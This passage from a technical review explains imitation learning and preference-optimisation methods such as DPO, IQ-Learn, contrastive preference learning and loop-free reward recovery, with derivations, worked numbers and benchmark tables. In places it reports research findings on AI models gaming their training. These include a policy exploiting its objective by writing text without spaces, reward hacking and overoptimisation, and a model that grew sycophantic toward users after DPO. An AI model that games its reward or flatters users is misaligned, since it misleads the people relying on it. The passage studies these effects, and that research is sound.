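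Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with one demonstration each. Its average score, scaled between a random policy and the expert, was 16 per cent higher than its competitors'. It beat cloning and IQ-Learn even though both had access to the expert's actions. When the researchers switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, the new method kept nearly all of its performance, while the adversarial methods lost much of theirs. This supports the claim that the method is less fragile, but every task lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so the tests could not reveal the problems that IQ-Learn had with episodes that end early.

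The designer also has to choose how the program learns its features, and the agent can match the expert only in ways that the features capture. Features trained to predict the next state worked best. Random features did well on four-legged robots but not on the others. The agent also still has to discover good behaviour through practice, which is a problem in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning too.

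### Working backwards from a policy to a reward

A method can remove the loop between reward and policy but keep the reward model. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by reversing the usual order, first cloning the expert and then working out which reward would explain the clone. Several members of their team also developed PIRO.

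The clone is a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To learn this, a network practises on expert actions with noise added. It ends up knowing, for any action, which small change would make the action more typical of the expert. In mathematical terms, it learns the slope of $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action. If the expert is soft-optimal, $\log\pi_E$ is $Q - V$ divided by the temperature $\varepsilon$. Since $V$ does not depend on the action,

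$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) = \varepsilon\,\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a\mid s)$$

(This is the case where the reference behaviour is uniformly random.) The rest follows in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a Q-function whose slope matches the diffusion policy's, and which rates expert actions slightly above nearby ones. Then compute the value of each state from it.
2. Estimate how far to shift all the Q-values of each state up or down, because the slope shows only how actions in the same state compare.
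3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value, and train a reward network on the results.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. Suppose an expert grips a handle with forces that are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, a force of 0.5 then has a Q-value half a point below the best. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same force is 2 points below the best. More consistent behavior therefore makes the force seem to matter more, even if the expert is consistent only out of habit.

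The demonstrations also don't determine the shift in the second stage, so the program chooses one that keeps the implied rewards small and gives end states a value of zero. Adding $b(s)$ to each state's Q-values changes the implied reward by $b(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b(s')]$. This is potential-based shaping with potential $-b$, so in theory the choice should not affect the best policy. But when Chen and colleagues left this stage out, performance fell on every task they tested, perhaps because shaping can still make a reward easier or harder to learn from.

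The main gain was in speed. The table gives training times in hours, and those for the loop-free method include training the diffusion policy:

| Task | AIRL | IQ-Learn | Fastest earlier method | Loop-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| Large maze | 6.88 | 10.88 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen tasks | 9.55 | 13.72 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 1.57 | 8.55 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
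| Turning a pen | 4.83 | 14.88 | 3.79 | 1.71 |

The loop-free method was about two to three times as fast as the fastest earlier one, but its measured time includes only learning the reward. Using that reward requires training a policy on it afterwards. IQ-Learn, which has no reward model, took longer than AIRL on all five tasks, so removing the reward model did not in itself save time.

Across these tasks and a medium-sized maze, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues had reported 0.99 for IQ-Learn on Hopper, but they compared total rewards over whole attempts, which can agree even when the rewards for single steps do not. The loop-free method performed worse when Chen and colleagues gave it half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because it learns the Q-function from the neighbourhood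 of expert actions.

A simpler way to avoid the loop is to reward whatever the expert does often. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) trains successor features on the demonstrations alone and uses the length of the resulting vector as the reward. The reward never depends on the agent's policy, so the two cannot destabilise each other. To stop the network from overrating unfamiliar behaviour, the method adds noise to the demonstrations and trains the network to give lower rewards the further a step strays from the original. Agents trained with this reward on recorded data were competitive with cloning and with agents that had the true reward. But the correction works only close to the demonstrations, and Azad and colleagues warn that an agent free to explore could still find distant states that the network overrates.

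## How can human preferences train a policy without a reward model?

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons don't give an agent actions to copy, so researchers usually trained a reward model on them first. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, showed in 2023 that a language model can learn from comparisons by supervised training alone. DPO was appealing largely because the pipeline it replaced took a lot of compute and was easy to get wrong.

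### Four networks and 25 details

The reinforcement learning stage of that pipeline typically used the PPO algorithm. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the four networks that PPO loads into memory: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and a value model that predicts the eventual reward. If each has 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which take up 28 gigabytes. During PPO training, the policy also has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score.

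In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts and recorded 25 implementation details, including ten for the reward model and six for PPO. For example, the reward model's score is meaningful only at the special marker that ends an answer, so an answer without the marker must be given a fixed score of −1. Dropout must also be off, because otherwise the same answer gets a different probability on each pass, which makes the drift penalty unreliable. The paper lists 14 settings for PPO and five for DPO.

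A language model judge preferred the summaries from their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. But in two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to write whole sentences without spaces. The judge preferred the summaries from those runs less than 20 per cent of the time, even though the runs scored higher than the others on the training objective.

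Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without searching for better ones. As with adversarial imitation, the method can be fairly reliable once someone has worked out the details. DPO avoids many of those details.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the two-stage pipeline's objective, which is the reward $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward, the best policy has a known formula:

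$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, one can use $\pi_r$ to rewrite the objective for any policy $\pi$ as

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

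Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponentials of the rewards divided by $\beta$ are 1 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.9 and 0.739, which add up to $Z = 1.639$. The best policy therefore gives the second answer a probability of 0.45, up from 0.1. For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation.

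DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the second answer's reward of 0.2 splits into 0.15 from the first term and 0.05 from the second. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a person's choice from the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*, $\hat r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which needs only the policy and the reference model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices means minimising

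$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution still allows any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can describe. It fixes only the part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone, and that part affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

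### One pair of answers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2 since the start of training, and the other answer's has fallen by 3. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3), or 0.5. The policy therefore predicts that a person would choose the preferred answer 62 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.47.

| Change in preferred answer | Change in other answer | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss |
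|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −10 | −40 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other answer down, in proportion to the probability that the policy gives to the wrong choice between them. This probability is 0.38 for the worked pair and would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

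The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the training procedure assumes that the reference model generated the answers. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers. Despite the second assumption, developers often reuse data built for other models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, every model trained on the same 378,301 pairs, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had built for its own model.

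How answer pairs are sampled affects training even when the current policy generates both answers. Feng and colleagues show that the common practice of sampling both directly from that policy doesn't update it in the direction that most increases true reward. Their method sometimes samples one answer from a version of the policy that exaggerates what it has learned and the other from a version that partly reverses it. This reduced labelling and computation by over 40 per cent when they collected new pairs after each pass through the data, although a reward model replaced the human judges.

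### Preferred answers can become less likely

In the last row of the table, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable, yet the loss is the lowest of the four because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both answers generally fell in their own DPO runs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same on test data and names similarity between the two answers as an important cause.

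According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step makes an answer more probable if it wins its comparisons more often than the policy predicts, and less probable if it wins less often. An answer that wins 70 per cent of its comparisons therefore becomes less probable if the policy predicts 80 per cent.

The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect *likelihood displacement*. It can be harmless if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing. But they can also mean the opposite, which happened even when a model was trained on a single prompt with one-word answers.

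### When the reference model stops mattering

The drift penalty can also have no effect on the solution. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the preferred answer wins every time. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this case the policy with the lowest loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, limits such as early stopping keep the policy close to the reference model, but the derivation doesn't include them.

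An alternative called IPO avoids this problem by training toward a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two changes in log-probability. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 5, which the pair in the worked example has already reached.

Hu and colleagues also object to both methods. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. These losses depend only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and for almost any data, some movement away from it lowers the loss.

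However, the theorem doesn't show how large the damage is. The meaning of "ideal" also matters. Hu and colleagues aim for a policy that gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences. In a small test with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO with a very weak penalty ended up always giving the first answer, which might suit someone who just wants the best answer.

One version of EXPO sets a target for each pair of answers that is a weighted average of the reference model's preference and people's. If the reference model's preference for one answer is 40 per cent and people's is 80 per cent, equal weights give a target of 60 per cent. If the two already agree, the target equals the reference model's preference, so training preserves behaviour that is already good. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public dialogue collection and on film reviews, EXPO had higher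 win rates than DPO and IPO.

### Judging a robot's choices

DPO treats a whole answer as a single action, but a clip of a robot contains many actions, each of which affects what comes next. Suppose two clips both end with the drawer shut, but the gripper moves towards the handle in the first and away from it in the second. Under a sparse reward for opening the drawer, both clips total zero, so the ordinary preference model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, although most would prefer the first.

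*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge regret instead, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one available. This model described a collected set of human preferences better than total reward did. Hejna and colleagues built contrastive preference learning on it. They measure regret with the *advantage*, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which in soft reinforcement learning equals $\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$ for the best policy. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

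$$\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{A}\gamma^t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{B}\gamma^t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

and training maximises this probability for the recorded choices. If the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.2 and 0.1, the sums are log 0.2 and log 0.02. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 1, the predicted preference for A is 91 per cent. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case in which each clip has one step and both start in the same state.

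Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if people follow the regret model and there are unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies have the same loss, and some of them favour actions that appear in no clip. They therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. Suppose the preferred clip's sum is −2, the rejected clip's is −4, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The margin is then −2 + 2, or 0. If both clips become more probable and each sum rises by 1, the margin rises to 0.5, whereas without $\lambda$ it would not change. The method thus favours policies that keep to recorded actions, but $\lambda$ has to be tuned, and better tuning would have improved their results.

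Contrastive preference learning was tested on six Meta-World tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main competitor was P-IQL, which learns a reward and then optimises a policy on the recordings. When the input was a list of positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods were about even. PPO did not consistently outperform contrastive preference learning, despite 3.84 million extra steps of practice.

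A program made the comparisons in those tests by following the regret model, which suited the new method. Hejna and colleagues argue that it should also have helped P-IQL, because a reward learned from such labels is well shaped. They then used 100 or 500 real human comparisons per task for two simulated walking robots:

| Robot and recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
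|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, partly expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The Preference Transformer also learns a reward first. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result in the second row came from the comparisons, which one person had made using rules planned in advance. Because there were so few comparisons, they also trained a network to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, and used it to label more pairs. This network cannot score a single step, so it is not a reward model, but it must still be trained in addition to the policy.

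### Which language models use DPO?

In recent training reports, DPO is often one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), *Limite 1B* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026) all report training with DPO or a close variant. *Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral, combines DPO with a reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of DPO, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists neither DPO nor RLHF.

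| Model | Main stages after pretraining | How preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | DPO |
| Instella-MoE | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning, distillation | DPO |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, three rounds of reinforcement learning | DPO |
| EngGPT2 | Fine-tuning, DPO variant | DPO |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Fine-tuning, online DPO | Both |
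| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, online DPO | Both |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and human feedback, distillation | Reward model |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation | No separate stage named |

In the first three models, DPO prepares the policy for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. DPO on pairs of answers improved the model, but further fine-tuning on only the preferred answers made it worse, so the useful information was in the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers.

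Much of that contrast did not come from human judgement. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer is the one from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer is from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this.

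In Mistral's online version of DPO, the current policy writes two answers and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. An answer that repeats itself endlessly automatically loses. *Ministral 3* reports that this method matched human preferences much better than DPO on fixed pairs. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage and gives an example in which the reward model is only 55 per cent confident, so the best margin for the pair is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Because this margin is finite, the reference model still affects the result, which it does not when each pair has one firm label.

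*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward applies to the policy's own answers rather than a fixed collection. Online DPO also uses the policy's own answers, but it too needs a reward model. NVIDIA's reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a language model that generates its judgements. NVIDIA's report cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the last reinforcement learning stage uses human feedback, following stages on verifiable tasks and software engineering. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has no preference stage.

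These developers publish their recipes, so they may not be typical of companies that don't. OpenAI offers DPO to its customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 pairs. The existence of the service doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own models.

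## What is lost when the reward model is skipped?

Several developers who train with DPO also use a reward model or run reinforcement learning afterwards, which suggests that a separate reward is still useful. In robotics, the oldest argument for a separate reward is that it should still describe the task after the robot or its surroundings change.

### A reward that repeats the old policy

A Q-function is a poor substitute after such a change, because it combines the task with the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state. Take the two-state drawer again, with a reward of 1 for every step it is open, a discount factor of 0.9 and no entropy bonus. Pulling opens the drawer and pushing shuts it, until someone reverses the controls. To get a reward from the old Q-function, the agent subtracts 0.9 times the value of the next state, which is now a different state:

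| State and command | True reward | Old Q-value | Implicit reward after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, pull | 0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Shut, push | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Open, pull | 1 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Open, push | 1 | 9.1 | 0.1 |

An agent retrained on the last column would always pull, and so keep the drawer shut. The same thing happens with other tasks and other changes, because the implicit reward equals

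$$Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') = \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \big[\gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

The second bracket is a potential-based shaping term, so it does not change which policy is best. The first bracket is zero for the action the old policy would take and negative for any worse action. The best policy for this reward is therefore the old policy, whatever the new dynamics are.

The designer can avoid this by computing the implicit rewards from steps recorded before the change. In the example, these rewards are exactly 0 for a shut drawer and 1 for an open one. But to apply them to new situations, the designer has to train a reward model on them, which the direct route was supposed to make unnecessary.

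Experiments on transfer have mostly compared a learned reward with a copied policy. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the AIRL test in which an ant loses the use of two legs. A policy trained with GAIL on the healthy ant scored −29.9 on the disabled one. New policies trained on rewards learned from the healthy ant scored 130.3 with AIRL, 145.5 with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and 232.5 with f-IRL, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. These scores come from each method's best runs, so they may overstate typical performance. *OPIRL* (2021) reports that copied policies that had been nearly optimal failed when the ant or the maze was changed. But in the maze, other methods with explicit rewards also fell short of near-optimal performance.

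Chen and colleagues tested PIRO's explicit reward by adding wind to a simulated lunar lander. A policy trained on that reward usually worked despite the wind, with some failures. None of these three tests includes a reward computed from a Q-function, so the case against implicit rewards is mainly mathematical.

An explicit reward can fail in the same way, as AIRL's unrestricted reward does. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that a discriminator's reward also depends on the policy the discriminator was trained against. The goal is a *disentangled* reward, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one that leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

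Whether a learned reward transfers to new dynamics depends largely on the demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that a reward can transfer to any dynamics if it is learned from at least two experts who share a goal but act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. Collecting demonstrations under several sets of dynamics takes a lot of effort, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) selects the dynamics expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. It reports that this substantially cuts the number of demonstrations needed.

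### What each network can represent

Language models don't have this problem because their dynamics never change. Each new token is added to the text. For these models, the argument for learning a separate reward is that a reward may be easier to learn from comparisons than a policy is.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared two-stage training with DPO by the objective they share, the true reward minus the drift penalty. They first assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so that the only limit is what each network can represent:

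| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both find the best policy | Two-stage training is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

With an accurate reward, the two-stage method can search for the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different one. Online DPO can still do worse than the two-stage method, even with the sampling method that Feng and colleagues designed for it. But if the policy network and the reward model are both too limited and can represent exactly the same rewards, DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

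Shi and colleagues expect a policy to reach its limits sooner than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to account at every token for how good the possible continuations are, while the reward model only has to score the finished answer. The policy's task amounts to learning a soft Q-function. This difference may be why developers can get acceptable results from small reward models. In one well-known case, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

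The policy's harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy writes two tokens, and only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect its reward. A reward model can take advantage of this by setting most of its weights to zero. The best policy's choice of first token also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow, and that can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the learned reward differences is at most proportional to

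$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model, and at least proportional to }\ \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is 69. Ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

The first bound assumes a search for the best small set of features, which can take far too long. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an upper bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and their lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. In the example, $d^2$ is a million comparisons, and with that many the upper bound for the faster method is 0.008 and the lower bound for DPO is 0.001. The proof therefore shows no advantage for a reward model that can be trained efficiently. It also assumes that the weights for the second token are already known.

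Their experiments support the argument more directly, though on a small scale. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another model's scores as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they limited the reward model instead. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model had a larger advantage over DPO's implicit reward when there was less data.

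The quality of the reward model may also explain why older comparisons of DPO and PPO disagreed. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO could beat PPO, but Shi and colleagues consider the reward model in that experiment relatively weak. They also cite Xu and others (2024), who found two-stage training stronger when it had a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and others (2024), who found that with a good reward model it could beat DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that DPO avoids the noise PPO gets from judging single samples, but that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

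### Is an answer easier to judge than to write?

A reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information than the comparisons themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons have the same solution under ideal conditions and with equally expressive networks. The paper then tests whether the two methods perform equally well in practice.

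One experiment compared ordinary DPO with online DPO, starting from the same language model and the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO trained a policy directly on the comparisons. The same comparisons were used to train a reward model, which differed from the policy only in having one extra layer. For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. Only the training data differed between the two methods; the settings and number of steps were the same. GPT-4o judged the summaries against reference summaries, and those from online DPO won more often. In a test with different amounts of data, online DPO's lead was always about 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human judgements.

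Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply made training easier. The advantage of using a reward model persisted with a narrow dataset, which counts against the idea that it came from more varied data. The explicit reward model did predict held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward, but that difference also needed an explanation.

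"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proposes that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Training a policy against the learned reward model then requires searching only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In support, the paper reports that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

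If their hypothesis is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when writing is as easy as judging. When they limited summaries to two words, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To compute this score, a model would need to know that person's summary, and could then copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement here. Both results fit the prediction, but the reward model may also have been less accurate on these unusual tasks, which would have had the same effect.

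In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of an answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the answer's exact words. If people prefer the answer "Yes", training makes "Yes" more probable but may make "Sure" less probable, even though it means the same thing.

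In their simplest test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model were always right on the original answers. When they reworded the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones ranked only 2 per cent of the pairs correctly, far below chance.

With real preference data, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

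| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards don't always generalise worse than explicit reward models. They were clearly better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code, though Razin and colleagues haven't established why.

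Another experiment tested whether an implicit reward is inaccurate because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. The task was to recognise a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit models judged new routes correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit models, but the implicit models never wrote a correct route.

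A model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as probable as they were at the start. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 148. A model that initially found a correct route once in a billion attempts could then score every correct route above every wrong one, but still find a correct route only once in about 7 million attempts.

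This counts against part of the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who say that implicit rewards predict comparisons less accurately because writing answers is difficult. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may still explain why two-stage training produces better policies. Both effects could matter, since a good policy has to write answers as well as rank them.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

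A policy trained with a direct method has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still get worse with too much training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. As the policies drifted further, GPT-4's ratings of their summaries rose and then fell.

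With weak penalties, the policies usually performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. Policies trained with IPO declined less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

The usual training measurements didn't reliably show when the summaries were getting worse. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a useful guide to summary quality. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers wasn't a reliable sign of decline either, because the summaries improved early in that fall. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites related evidence that making answers more likely doesn't necessarily improve performance and can reduce it.

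The main cause is that the comparisons leave too much undecided. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, DPO's loss is the same whether the policy gives them 0.5 each or 0.01 each, with 0.98 for C. A reward model trained on the same data would also have to extrapolate to score C. But in two-stage training the drift penalty applies to the policy's own answers, so it would penalize C if the reference model rarely gave that answer.

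More recent work supports this account. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the loss of probability to direct methods ignoring answers that appear in no comparison, and adds a regularisation term to correct it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which methods with fresh samples also deteriorated, but less than those with a fixed dataset. Its remedy, importance sampling, reweights stored answers to account for the difference between the current policy and the model that wrote them. But a better penalty may not be enough, since Swamy and colleagues report that adding to DPO a drift penalty on the policy's own answers narrows the gap with online methods without closing it.

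### The settings that remain

The direct route's other promise was less tuning. Each method still leaves the designer with choices to make:

| Method | Its own settings | Settings of the underlying training |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator-based (GAIL, DAC) | Discriminator size, learning rate, update frequency and regulariser; reward formula; treatment of the end of an attempt | All the usual ones for reinforcement learning, such as learning rates, discount factor and batch size |
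| RCE | How many steps to look ahead; how to combine the two classifiers | The same, with poor results at very low or high discount factors |
| IQ-Learn | Penalty strength α; which steps the penalty covers; treatment of the end of an attempt | The same, especially the entropy weight and the policy's learning rate |
| DPO | Penalty strength β; reference model; source of the answer pairs | Learning rate, batch size and length of training |

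DPO removes the most, because it replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. RCE and IQ-Learn remove the discriminator but keep the reinforcement learning algorithm and its settings. IQ-Learn also has a penalty that serves a similar purpose to the discriminator's regulariser.

DPO moves some of the tuning to other stages. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis showing that DPO depends strongly on the supervised model it starts from, so the designer has to train that model well first. Fixes for DPO can also add settings. *DPO-Shift* reduces the loss of probability by adjusting how much the rejected answer counts, and the designer has to choose the size of that adjustment.

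DPO's loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training, so that decision requires human judgements, a judge model or a reward model trained for the purpose. Learned rewards can be a poor guide too, as Hussenot and colleagues found with adversarial imitation.

Hussenot and colleagues compared methods on equal tuning budgets, but behavioural cloning was the only direct method they included. Swamy and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO at length, then used the same settings for online DPO. This makes online DPO's lead more convincing, but it doesn't show how sensitive either method is to its settings. Chen and colleagues gave PIRO and IQ-Learn equal computation, but not equal tuning.

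The claim that RCE, IQ-Learn and DPO are easier to tune is based mostly on counting their settings and on tests of one method at a time. Counting can mislead because one sensitive setting may take more work to tune than several that hardly matter.
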